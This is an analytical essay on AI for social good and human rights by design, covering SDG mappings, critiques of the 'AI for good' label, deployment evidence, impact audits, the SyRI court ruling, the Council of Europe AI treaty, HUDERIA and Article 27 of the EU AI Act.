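*The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020) was the most ambitious attempt to connect AI with the SDGs. Ten researchers wrote it, most of them in Sweden. One was Max Tegmark, who had also co-written the 2015 research agenda on beneficial AI. The team looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets, and settled the answers by consensus among experts. They found that AI could help with 134 targets (79 percent) and hinder 59 (35 percent).

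They then gave less weight to evidence poorly suited to its target. The table shows the share of targets before and after this step.

| Group of targets | AI could help | After weighting | AI could hinder | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 82% | 77% | 38% | 25% |
| Economy | 70% | 55% | 33% | 23% |
| Environment | 93% | 85% | 30% | 12% |
| All | 79% | 71% | 35% | 23% |

Weighting reduced the estimated harms more than the estimated benefits. Vinuesa and colleagues suspect that this is partly because AI researchers favour quantitative methods, which bias the results towards positive effects. They found only weak evidence of harm to the environment, and treated this as a gap in research rather than a sign that AI does little environmental harm.

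The lists of 134 and 59 targets overlap. There are only 169 targets in total, so at least 24 must be on both lists. One of these is ending extreme poverty. AI can help aid agencies find poor areas using satellite images, but it can also raise the qualifications people need to get a job.

The figures count the targets that AI might help (134) or hinder (59). Each target counts once, whether the effect would be large or small, so the totals don't show that AI would do more good than harm. One large harm could outweigh ten small benefits. Vinuesa and colleagues also warn that many of the studies behind the positive findings took place in laboratories, with small data sets or prototypes.

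In a later mapping, *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the size of the effects. They reviewed 131 studies of AI that individuals choose to use, such as voice assistants and health apps, and scored each use from −3 to +3 for its effect on an SDG. The average was slightly positive, at +1.02. For the goal of peace, justice and strong institutions, it was slightly negative, at −0.21, because of misinformation and deceptive chatbots.

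The average covers only 121 of the 342 uses, because the studies contained no information about impact for the other 221. One researcher scored those 121 based on how each article described the effects, and the articles mostly relied on earlier literature. Apps that people choose for themselves also differ from a charity's project for people who may have no choice.

### "AI for not bad"

*AI for Not Bad* argues against the label "AI for social good". Jared Moore wrote the paper while working at the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Mumbai, one of the laboratories that use the label for their work.

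1. A project is not good simply because it deals with health, poverty or another worthy domain.
2. Anyone who calls a project good should therefore say what "good" means.
3. AI has costs of its own. It uses electricity and expensive engineers, it depends on low-paid people who label data, and others may later use the data for purposes nobody agreed to.
4. A project is good only if its benefits outweigh these costs.
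5. People who use the label seldom define "good" or count the costs, so they have not earned it. "AI for not bad" would be more honest.

IBM's cancer software makes the first premise hard to dispute. For the second, Moore suggests a definition that draws on the capability approach, as London and Heidari's account of benefit does. Under this definition, a good project gives people more power over their lives, deals with the structural causes of oppression, and does at least as well as other uses of similar resources. Moore admits this is still vague, and mainly wants people to argue about which definition to use.

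As an example of the third premise, officials gathered data to share out help among people on parole, and the data was later used in a model that predicted who would commit another crime. But other activities have drawbacks like these too. A health service could train more nurses instead of using a phone app to screen babies for birth defects, but that would also take money, fuel and perhaps some badly paid labour. Moore even counts the cleaners and canteen workers whose work allows graduate students to write research papers. By that standard, every human activity has hidden drawbacks, and AI is no worse in this respect than other activities, such as running a school.

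The comparison in Moore's definition is therefore more useful than the net gain in the fourth premise, and the two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the app costs £100,000 and finds 40 babies in time for treatment, while nurses trained with the same money would have found 60. The app is a net gain by almost any measure, but the health service should still have trained the nurses.

The proposed new name is also unjustified when a project's makers have never weighed its benefits against its drawbacks, because they have not shown that the project is "not bad" either. A neutral name, such as "AI in maternity care", would be safer.

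### The charge of technosolutionism

Better accounting would answer Moore's objection, but Ben Green, whose paper *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) Moore draws on, has a more political one. Practitioners often defend a modest project by saying that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. Green replied that data science "lacks any theories or discourse" on what "perfect" or "good" means, and that practitioners simply assume small reforms built around technology are the way to improve society.

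Green's example was USC's centre for AI and social good, which worked on crime prediction. If a police force treats some neighbourhoods unjustly, software that helps it send patrols there more efficiently also makes the injustice more efficient, and leaves the conditions that led to the crime unchanged. Fixing errors in the software would not remove this harm, because the errors do not cause it, and might make it worse.

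Critics use the term technosolutionism for the mistake of treating a political or social problem as one that technology can solve. Abeba Birhane runs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and her speech at the 2025 ITU summit caused a dispute with the organisers. In the interview *AI for Good* (Birhane, 2026), she argued that ending hunger or violence against women takes political will and negotiation, which no AI system can supply. She added that today's systems learn from data full of inequality and stereotypes, and compared using them for social good to "building a palace with rotting wood".

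Birhane would drop the label "AI for good" and put the money into small projects that communities run for themselves, which seldom use the label. She also wants governments to stop adopting AI based on promises and to demand sound evidence that a system does the good its sellers claim, in addition to documenting its risks.

Her argument about political will holds in some cases but not others. A map showing which villages have run out of food is useless if the government is starving them on purpose, but very useful if the government has lorries full of grain and does not know where to send them. The experts whom Bankhwal and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction. They thought AI could help where it removes an obstacle to other work and where the necessary data exists, for example by predicting which water pipes will leak.

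Birhane's demand for evidence is the strongest part of her case, and it applies to her own proposal too. She says she knows of many small organisations doing excellent work, but in the interview she does not name them or measure their results.

Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet test the label "AI for good" on welfare. Many governments now use software to check claimants' identity, decide whether they qualify, calculate payments and look for fraud. Officials present this as a better service for everyone, and it concerns poverty, so it is easy to call it AI for good. But people who need the money have little choice about handing over their data. If the software wrongly stops a payment, they have to get the bureaucracy to correct the mistake while they have nothing to live on.

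The worst case that Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet cite is a man in India who starved to death because of a technical problem with the identity card that entitled him to food. His death shows how badly a small fault can hurt someone without the means to appeal, though the problem may not have involved AI, and one death is not enough to judge whether such systems do more harm than good overall. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet recommend small, local projects designed with the people affected.

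### In defence of the label

Supporters can reply that few of them hold the view the critics attack. Bankhwal and colleagues write that AI "is not a magic bullet", and Floridi and colleagues doubt that AI will solve any entrenched social problem on its own. A charity can use AI to find leaking pipes without believing that fixing them will end poverty. Green could answer that the charity should still ask whether the pipes are the best use of its time. That is fair, but structural change may take decades, and people without water need it sooner.

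The label also draws researchers to problems they would otherwise have good career reasons to avoid. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, interviewed people who build AI systems for social problems. One recalled having to "smuggle" this work into conferences as an example at the end of a paper about methods. Several large AI conferences now have special sections for social impact, where reviewers give more weight to usefulness. These sections would have been harder to set up without a shared name for the work.

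The best defence of AI for good is a project that measurably works. In 2021, Bryan Wilder and colleagues reported a clinical trial with 713 homeless young people in a large American city. In one group, AI chose peer leaders to encourage others to use condoms and get tested for HIV. In a second, the best-connected people became the leaders, which is the usual method in public health. A third group had no intervention. Behaviour that carries a high risk of HIV fell by a statistically significant amount only in the first group. The trial made the comparison that Moore asks for.

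Weather forecasting could help far more people. Bankhwal and colleagues describe GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind that forecasts the world's weather ten days ahead. They report that agencies such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts use it, but not how many people it has protected. An earlier warning of a storm can save lives, but only if officials order an evacuation and people have somewhere to go and a way to get there.

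The HIV trial shows that AI for good can be more than publicity, but one trial cannot show how typical such results are.

### How many projects get used

For the McKinsey report, Bankhwal and colleagues surveyed about 60 experts, 72 percent of whom said that most efforts so far had concentrated on research and innovation instead of adoption and scaling. Majumdar and colleagues misread this as showing that 72 percent of projects never leave research and development. An expert could have given that answer while believing that 55 percent of efforts were mainly research, or 95 percent. Nobody had followed a set of projects to see how many came into use.

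Of the 600 uses of AI collected in the McKinsey report, 492, or 82 percent, had led to at least one deployment. This more encouraging figure also needs careful reading, because a use would count as deployed if it had succeeded once anywhere in the world, even if 200 other attempts had been abandoned. McKinsey's *From job placement to disaster relief* reports that most are still in early pilot phases.

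There is better evidence about AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by planning and acting, often over many steps. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social good, published between 2015 and 2026. Only 28 of them (25 percent) reported any real-world test or deployment. Of those, 23 described small tests and five described deployment in the field. Most of the remaining 84 papers presented an idea or a simulation.

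The field's novelty does not seem to explain this, since papers from the recent wave reported real-world use or tests about as often (25 percent) as older ones (28 percent). Nemkova and colleagues object to authors promising social benefits based on simulations. They do not think every paper should include a deployment, because releasing an untested system on vulnerable people could do harm.

They also found that 82 of the papers (73 percent) named no place where the system would be used. Another 16 claimed a broad or global scope, and the remaining 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. The most common goal was peace, justice and strong institutions, with 39 papers, but only one of those named a particular place. This is odd because legal systems differ between countries far more than human anatomy does, so an agent that advises claimants in Kenyan courts would be of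 little use in Brazil.

Two language models did most of the coding, using only titles and abstracts. One author independently coded 50 papers, including many on which the models had disagreed, and matched the models on deployment only 70 percent of the time, so the 25 percent figure is approximate. The finding about places is more reliable because the team checked it by hand for all 112 papers. But some of these papers may name a place in the full text, so the result describes how researchers present their work more than what they did.

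Majumdar and colleagues' interviews are more useful than their statistic, because they help to explain why projects stall. Between March and August 2025 they interviewed 26 researchers about 33 projects, and added five projects of their own. Technical failure was rarely the only cause. Universities reward frequent publication, so a doctoral student who spends months making software work for a charity falls behind classmates who write three papers a year. Charities depend on volunteers who leave soon after being trained. One team spent months on a project before its partner realised that it had never collected the necessary data.

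Some projects addressed a problem that the people working in the field did not have. A senior official was enthusiastic about AI for protecting wildlife, but the rangers told the researchers, "we just need better shoes". They also wanted better guns, because the poachers were better armed. This clearly illustrates Green and Birhane's argument, although the rangers needed equipment rather than a change in the structure of society.

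Even a successful system may disappear when the researchers leave. One interviewee had worked on HIV prevention at drop-in centres, where the research team supplied both the algorithm and the intervention. The interviewee thought the centres would have loved to continue but could not have provided the intervention themselves. Another interviewee estimated that software for a sophisticated deployment would cost millions of dollars. According to Bankhwal and colleagues, 55 percent of foundation grants for AI work on the SDGs are for $250,000 or less.

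Money also tends to stay in rich countries. McKinsey reports that, in a database of mostly American foundations, only 10 percent of such grants between 2018 and 2023 went to organisations with headquarters in low- or middle-income countries. This makes it less likely that the people affected by social problems will choose which ones to solve.

The interview sample is also biased. Majumdar and colleagues recruited people who had published papers on such projects, mostly at universities in rich countries, so they heard little from researchers whose projects failed before publication. They did not interview the charities or the rangers. Partners whom researchers remember as uncommitted may have had good reasons for holding back.

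The small community projects that Birhane favours would avoid some of these obstacles. People who live with a problem are less likely to misunderstand it, and they do not need to publish. But the projects would still need money, data and someone to maintain the software over several years.

### Auditing a project after it has started

*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) proposes the Impact-AI method for checking what projects achieve. Researchers at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin developed the method with non-governmental organisations. Outside auditors interview the people involved in a project that is already in use. They ask who runs it, how it is meant to bring about the change it promises, what model and data it uses, and how it affects society, the environment and the economy. The auditors use a catalogue of criteria to rate the answers and publish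 them in a form the public can understand.

The method combines two standards, public interest and sustainability. For public interest, a project should meet five criteria:

- a public justification that explains why it uses AI and why AI does better than the alternatives
- equity, in its purpose and in its design
- a real chance for the people affected to shape it
- technical safeguards, including accuracy, good data, privacy and security
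- openness, so that outsiders can check whether it does what it should.

Sustainability requires considering future generations and people far away, whom a project for one town might overlook. In judging sustainability, Züger and colleagues put the environment first, then society, then the economy, because society and the economy both depend on a habitable planet. They doubt that anyone can calculate whether AI as a whole helps or harms the climate, so they prefer to examine projects one at a time.

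The criteria address several of the critics' objections. The public justification covers Moore's comparison with other uses of the same resources, and asking for it early enough would have brought up the rangers' shoes. The chance to shape the project meets the criticism from Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet. Green's objection is harder to meet, because an auditor who already accepts the way the police work might approve a crime prediction project.

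An audit of this kind also depends heavily on what people are willing to say and on what they have recorded. If a care service never counted serious injuries before it installed fall detectors, interviews cannot show whether the detectors have reduced them. Züger and colleagues want to supply material for public debate. They do not claim to certify that a project serves the public interest, and their method does not check whether it complies with the law.

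The Impact-AI method would still have been useful in the town where the care service halved its home visits. The usability testers sat with the woman and asked whether she could cancel an alarm. Impact-AI auditors would also ask the managers why the service chose detectors over visits, whether clients had any say, and what happened to the savings. If the managers replied that they would have had to cut the visits anyway, the auditors could ask to see the budget, though the managers could refuse to show it.

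## Human rights by design: building legal duties into AI systems

Supporters of human rights by design want auditors' questions to have legal force. Without it, an auditor can do little if, for example, a care service refuses to show its budget. Supporters also want the makers of an AI system to work out which rights it could violate, and change the design accordingly, before anyone uses it. Makers who get this wrong would have to answer to a regulator or a court.

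### Where the idea came from

Privacy was the first right that engineers tried to build into systems. In the 1990s Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, began to promote "privacy by design", the idea that a system should protect personal data through the way it works. A fall detector that analyses images inside the flat and sends out only an alarm protects privacy better than one that streams video to an office and relies on the staff's promise not to watch. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required a version of privacy by design since 2018.

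Value sensitive design, which the American computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the same decade, covers other values too. Designers who follow it also study people who never use a product but may be harmed by it, such as visitors to the flat.

The legal side of human rights by design draws heavily on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. A company should carry out "human rights due diligence", which means finding out whom it might harm, consulting them, acting on the findings and checking whether that helped. The principles are not a treaty, so a company that ignores them breaks no law unless its own country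 has made them law.

Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups applied this thinking to machine learning in the 2018 Toronto Declaration. They focused on equality and discrimination, and called for "prompt and effective remedies" against those responsible for violations.

### Borrowing from the oil industry

Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, welcomed proposals like the Toronto Declaration but thought they included too little about enforcement. Yeung and colleagues had even less confidence in the ethics codes that companies write for themselves. These codes seldom explain what to do when two values conflict, whereas courts have decided conflicts between rights for decades, and their judgments can guide engineers in later cases. Companies also have strong reasons to break a voluntary code when the first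 to reach the market can win most of the customers. Yeung and colleagues mention the American nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident as one of the few industries where self-regulation worked, because another accident at any one company would have hurt them all.

Their alternative has four principles, all of which they want written into law.

1. Design and deliberation. Developers design for human rights from the start. If a system poses a high risk, they consult the people it would affect and redesign it to reduce the risk.
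2. Assessment, testing and evaluation. Developers test the system and its data before release and regularly afterwards, and record any harm that users or the public report.
3. Independent oversight, investigation and sanction. A regulator with enough money and technical skill can investigate developers and punish them.
4. Traceability, evidence and proof. Developers document their main decisions and test results, and the system keeps logs that outsiders can audit.

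Remedies for victims are not a separate principle, but the logs would give a victim something to prove a case with.

The model for the regulator's work is the "safety case" used in offshore drilling. An oil company has to persuade the regulator that it has identified and can control every major hazard, and the regulator can reject its case. The company also has a general duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, so filling in the forms is not enough. Applying this approach to AI would shift the burden of proof. A police force that wanted to use facial recognition in the street would have to show that its system respected rights, and might need a licence first. At present, people misidentified by such a system usually have to show that it fails to respect rights.

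Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases have critics. A company that has to argue that its rig is safe tends to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook hazards. This problem is probably worse for rights, because a rig explosion is obvious, but a man whom software wrongly ranks last for a job may never find out.

The proposal also needs methods that did not exist in 2019. To work out what a new system must do, software engineers mostly ask the customer paying for it. Yeung and colleagues found no tradition of designing for human rights in any of the engineering fields they discussed, and offered a research agenda instead of a finished method.

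### Turning privacy into design requirements

Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, address the engineers' part of the problem. They start with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and place human dignity at the top of a diagram. Freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life are below it, with more familiar aims such as privacy, transparency, safety and non-discrimination on the level below those. Designers then turn each aim into norms, which are properties the system should have in a particular setting, and each norm into requirements that an engineer or manager can carry out.

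In some settings, for example, privacy may mean that people consent to the use of their data, that the data stays confidential and that people can have it erased. Consent then requires a system that stays off until the person opts in. Confidentiality might require homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

For the fall detector, the team would carry out three kinds of investigation. It would first list the people whose privacy is at stake, including the woman, her daughter, her visitors and the care workers. It would then interview them, and might learn that the woman doesn't mind a sensor in the kitchen but hates the idea of one in the bathroom, and that her visitors want to know when a camera is on. Finally, the engineers would build and test a prototype.

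| Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|
| The woman consents to monitoring in each room | Each sensor stays off until she switches it on |
| Nobody watches her | The device analyses the images itself and sends out only an alarm |
| She can erase her data | One button deletes the records in the flat and at the care service |
| Visitors know about the sensors | A light shows when a sensor is on |

The investigations overlap, and a test result can make the team start again. If the woman never switches on the bathroom sensor, the detector will miss falls on the hardest floor in the flat, and the team may look for a sensor that registers an impact without taking pictures. The third requirement conflicts with the traceability that Yeung and colleagues want, because once she has deleted the records, nobody can prove that the detector failed to call an ambulance. The team could keep a log of only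 alarms and faults for a year, but someone has to decide whether this exception is fair.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven say that people adopt each requirement in the diagram "for the sake of" a norm, and each norm for the sake of a value. No level follows logically from the one above. The diagram lets critics point to the exact link they reject. For example, a visitor might accept that she should know about the sensors but object that nobody will understand a small light.

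The method can also show that a machine should not take over a task. The aim of lifting a patient out of bed is to move them safely, and a robot might do that well. But when a nurse does the lifting, the two also get to know each other, and patients who trust a nurse are more honest about their symptoms. A care service that examined its home visits this way would see that they serve more purposes than checking whether a client has fallen. If no design meets an important norm, Aizenberg and van den Hoven think the designers should reject AI for that purpose, just as a regulator would reject a bridge that failed its safety standard.

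Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave some hard questions open, including who chooses the people to consult and how to tell whether those people agree. Agreement is also an awkward test for rights. If 19 clients are happy with bathroom cameras and one objects, the right to privacy mainly protects the one who objects. Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat rights as values to design for and set aside how courts interpret them. Designers can then go further than the law requires, but a team that relied on consensus alone could also produce a design that a court would forbid.

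### The proportionality test and SyRI

Courts handle such conflicts with a proportionality test. The European Convention on Human Rights allows no exceptions to a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, but it lets governments limit many others. A limit must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, be necessary, and not do more harm than good. As Yeung and colleagues explain, a government may restrict free speech to protect someone's privacy, but only as far as necessary.

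The best-known application of human rights law to an automated system concerns SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the Netherlands used to look for welfare and tax fraud. A law that took effect in 2014 let public bodies link up to 17 categories of data about the residents of a neighbourhood, including their work, taxes, property, debts and benefits. Software compared the records, with names replaced by codes, against a secret risk model. If someone matched, officials restored the name, examined the case and could issue a risk report marking the person as worth investigating.

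Civil society groups and two well-known writers sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. The District Court of The Hague decided the case on 5 February 2020.

| Step | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Did SyRI interfere with a right? | Yes. Linking the data and issuing risk reports interfered with the right to respect for private life. |
| Did it have a clear enough basis in law? | The court left this open, because SyRI failed a later step. |
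| Did it have a legitimate aim? | Yes. Fighting fraud protects public money and support for the welfare system. |
| Was the interference necessary and proportionate? | No. The safeguards were too weak for an interference of this size. |

The state had taken some steps to protect privacy. The law limited the categories of data, the software worked on coded records at first, and officials had to delete risk reports within two years. A report alone did not stop anyone's benefits, because an investigator still had to look into the case.

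The court considered this insufficient, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The state had kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to it, and the judges could not verify the state's description of the software. Officials did not have to tell people about risk reports on them, so those people could hardly contest the reports. SyRI had also run only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The court saw a danger that the model would link poverty or a migrant background with fraud, and without seeing the model it could not tell whether the state had prevented this. No independent body checked in advance whether a project needed so much data.

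The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the European Convention, and the government did not appeal. In *Artificial intelligence for public good*, Ibison groups SyRI with welfare and employment systems in Denmark and Poland that have also led to disputes over transparency, discrimination and human rights.

The judges did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, or to compare the fraud it uncovered with the distress it caused, as someone judging it by its effects would have wanted to do. The ruling also left room for better fraud software. The state's worry about fraudsters was reasonable, but it only justified hiding the model from claimants. An independent inspector could still have examined it in confidence, and officials could have told people about the risk reports on them once the investigation was over.

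The last step of the test requires judges to compare things that have no common unit, such as privacy and public money, so another court might have weighed them differently. The ruling also came six years after the law took effect. Human rights by design should raise the same questions while the software is still being planned, when changing it is cheaper and nobody has yet come under suspicion.

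### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. On 5 September 2024, it opened a treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius, called the Framework Convention for short (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty obliges governments to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement.

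Several of the Convention's articles address the faults that the court found in SyRI. When an AI system may significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that those affected get enough information to contest its decisions and can complain to an authority. Governments must also have risks assessed repeatedly, consider the views of people whose rights are at stake where appropriate, and set up independent oversight. They must consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses. Each government reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, but the Convention does not create an international court.

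It also has wide exemptions.

- Governments need not apply it to AI that protects their national security interests.
- It does not cover national defence at all.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights.

*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the convention's security exemption a "blanket" one. That is slightly too strong, since security agencies must still comply with international human rights law, but they need not provide the risk assessments or information needed to check whether they do. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who found the convention's principles so broad and "fraught with caveats" that she questioned whether anyone could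 enforce them effectively.

Governments can either apply the Convention's main obligations to private companies or take unspecified "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations through its AI Act.

By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe counts all G7 members among the signatories, though France, Germany and Italy are on the Dutch list only through the EU. The treaty takes effect a little over three months after the fifth ratification, and according to the Council of Europe, at least three of the five must come from its own member states. Four more ratifications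 are therefore needed, at least three of them from member states, since the EU is not one.

### HUDERIA and Article 27

Governments and companies can already use a method called HUDERIA to assess an AI system's effects on human rights. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024, building on a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds lists of risk factors for the method's first stage.

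Suppose a town wants software to pick out welfare claims for investigation. Its team starts by describing the software, its data and the people it could affect, and considers whether AI suits the problem. It then estimates the risks, which determines how thorough the rest of the review needs to be. Next it consults claimants and others, assesses each risk in more detail, and writes a plan to reduce the risks and give victims a remedy. It repeats the review as the software or its surroundings change.

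The team judges each possible harm by four variables. Scale is how serious the harm is, and wrongly losing a month's rent would count as serious. Scope includes how many people the harm affects, for how long, and whether they are especially vulnerable. Reversibility is whether the town can repair the harm. It can repay the money but may not be able to undo an eviction. These three make up severity, which the team considers together with the fourth variable, probability. Like the method of judging AI by its outcomes, HUDERIA considers consequences, but it has no step in which the team subtracts the harms from the town's savings, and the treaty's duties still apply to a government that has joined it.

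HUDERIA has no legal force, and the Council of Europe does not even intend it as a guide to interpreting the treaty. Article 27 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, is binding. It requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The assessment must cover:

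- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they might suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The organisation must send the results to the authority that supervises the AI market. The EU has delayed the start of Article 27 and other high-risk rules for stand-alone systems until December 2027.

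A ministry planning a new SyRI would have to write down which neighbourhoods the system would cover and how it might affect people there, which could embarrass the ministry into changing the plan. But the ministry would be assessing its own project. Article 27 does not require it to consult residents, or expressly require it to drop the system if the risks are too high. Yeung and colleagues wanted a regulator who could reject a developer's case, but Article 27 does not provide for that. It also does not cover most private employers, so a supermarket chain can use high-risk hiring software without such an assessment, although it still has other duties under the Act.

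### What rights leave out

John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks human rights are essential to the ethics of AI but only part of it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he uses rights to criticise Stuart Russell's version of beneficial AI, which Tasioulas reads as aiming to satisfy as many human preferences as possible. He objects that this would have allowed the Romans to feed a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators enjoyed it, whereas a right to life forbids it regardless of the number of spectators.

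But Tasioulas also rejects the "comforting notion" that a single master concept, such as human rights or trustworthiness, can settle the ethics of AI. AI affects the environment in ways that matter apart from their effects on people. And nobody has a right to some important values, such as mercy and solidarity. Suppose a welfare office has overpaid a widower by €900, and he has spent the money on his wife's funeral. He has no right to keep it, but a kind official might let him. A team that designed the office's software only to respect rights would have no reason to give her that option.

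Solidarity is a less clear case, because the EU Charter has a chapter on it, with rights to social security and housing assistance. Aizenberg and van den Hoven derive design requirements from it, including discretion in individual cases, which might help the widower too. The law can therefore turn part of solidarity into rights, but it can hardly require an official to be kind.

Tasioulas cares about procedures as well as results. He suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosing cancer, so a patient need not mind whether the diagnosis comes from a doctor or a machine. But a defendant whom a robot judge sends to prison loses something even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's would be, because the machine is not a fellow citizen and cannot answer for its decision. A human rights lawyer might argue that this loss falls under the right to a fair trial. If the courts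 agreed, they would expand the list of rights to cover it, but only after accepting Tasioulas's reasons.

Supporters of a rights-based approach can concede most of this. Yeung and colleagues claim only that human rights cover many of the concerns in AI ethics, and describe them as a basic minimum. Chatham House calls it a myth that ethics holds all the answers, but wants policymakers to use both ethics and human rights. The objection, which Sigfrids and colleagues also raised against "human-centric" policy, counts against a government that only checks for rights violations, but it is no reason to skip the check.

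Rights also work better against harms to individuals than against harms to a whole society. If a news app makes a million readers slightly worse informed, no single reader has much of a case, although the effect may harm the country's next election. The treaty partly addresses this by protecting democracy and the rule of law alongside human rights. It does less about economic harm. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

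Groups can also go to court. Civil society organisations brought the SyRI case, so no claimant had to prove that a risk report had harmed her. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. It ruled for an association of older women but rejected the claims of four individual members because they had not shown that they were personally affected enough. People can therefore bring environmental damage before a human rights court when it harms them, but this is much harder when the damage harms only wildlife.

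### Companies and countries beyond the reach of the law

Human rights treaties bind states, but companies develop most AI. A person whose rights a company ignores usually has to rely on national law, which in some countries offers little help. The Framework Convention does not fully close this gap, because it lets governments choose how to deal with private companies.

The gap is smaller where governments have passed such laws. Data protection and discrimination law already bind companies in the EU, and the AI Act will add to their duties. Investors and customers can also judge companies elsewhere by the UN Guiding Principles. This puts useful pressure on companies, but the Principles used this way resemble the voluntary ethics codes that Yeung and colleagues distrust.

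Other critics doubt that human rights are universal. Aizenberg and van den Hoven admit that rights are contested and that other cultures may choose other values, so they claim only that the Charter expresses values EU states share. Yeung and colleagues go further and treat human rights as basic moral entitlements that everyone has regardless of local law. In support of this view, every UN member has ratified at least one of the core human rights treaties. But governments ratify treaties for many reasons, and governments that imprison journalists have often promised to protect free speech.

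Only five of the AI treaty's 21 signatories are outside Europe and the Caucasus (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and none is in Africa. Support for the treaty is limited so far, but a government's refusal to sign may not reflect what its citizens want. People in Nairobi may care as much as people in Oslo about a secret file that marks them as likely frauds.

### Rights that do not fit into code

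An engineer can program a sensor to stay off until someone switches it on, but equal treatment is harder to program. Aizenberg and van den Hoven point out that leaving ethnicity out of the data is not enough, because other data, such as a postcode, may reveal it. Engineers can instead measure whether a system treats groups alike, but they must first choose a measure.

Suppose fraud-detection software screens 1,000 claimants in each of two neighbourhoods. In Northside 100 claimants are committing fraud, and in Southside 20 are. In both places the software catches 80 percent of the claimants committing fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones.

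| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flagged claimants who are honest | 36% | 75% |

An honest person has the same 5 percent risk of being flagged in either place, which seems fair, but three out of four flags in Southside are wrong. Investigators who trust flags equally in both places will mostly harass innocent people there. The engineers could make flags equally reliable in both places, but then honest people would face different risks or the software would catch different shares of the frauds. They cannot equalise all three as long as fraud rates differ and the software makes mistakes. Human rights law forbids discrimination but does not prescribe a formula for fairness, and a judge might first ask why fraud seems more common in Northside, or whether inspectors have simply looked harder there.

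Software can also disadvantage people on grounds that no law mentions, such as how they move a mouse during a job test. Parliamentarians from the Council of Europe's equality committee have warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge", according to PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly. In September 2026 the Council of Europe launched a tool to help people detect such discrimination and find redress (*How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?*, 2026).

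The best reply is that the town can design for a right without writing it as a formula. It can choose a measure of fairness with the people affected, publish its reasons, tell claimants when the software has flagged them, and pay someone to hear their complaints. These are design requirements too, though most of them concern the office that uses the software. They also cost money every year, so a town that bought the software to save on staff may be tempted to leave them out.

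### The open letter of October 2026

On 2 October 2026 a coalition of 80 organisations and experts endorsed MAP-AI's open letter *Centering human rights in AI governance*. MAP-AI is a joint project of a research centre at the National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups. The letter welcomed the growing concern about AI among company leaders and employees. It also warned that new worries should not draw attention away from harms that researchers and journalists have documented for years, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers.

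The signatories want governments to base their AI rules and their cooperation with one another on international human rights law. They ask leading AI companies to commit to the UN Guiding Principles and similar standards, or to apply them more fully if they already have. They also want the rules to be well justified, narrowly tailored and enforced with due process. This is close to a proportionality test for regulators, which a government would fail if it closed down an opposition newspaper's website in the name of AI safety.

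They insist that urgency does not justify making rules in secret. People from outside the companies should be closely involved, to stop the industry from capturing its regulators and governments from abusing their powers. Involving them could slow the response to a sudden danger, but secret rules written in a hurry may miss the danger or create a new one.

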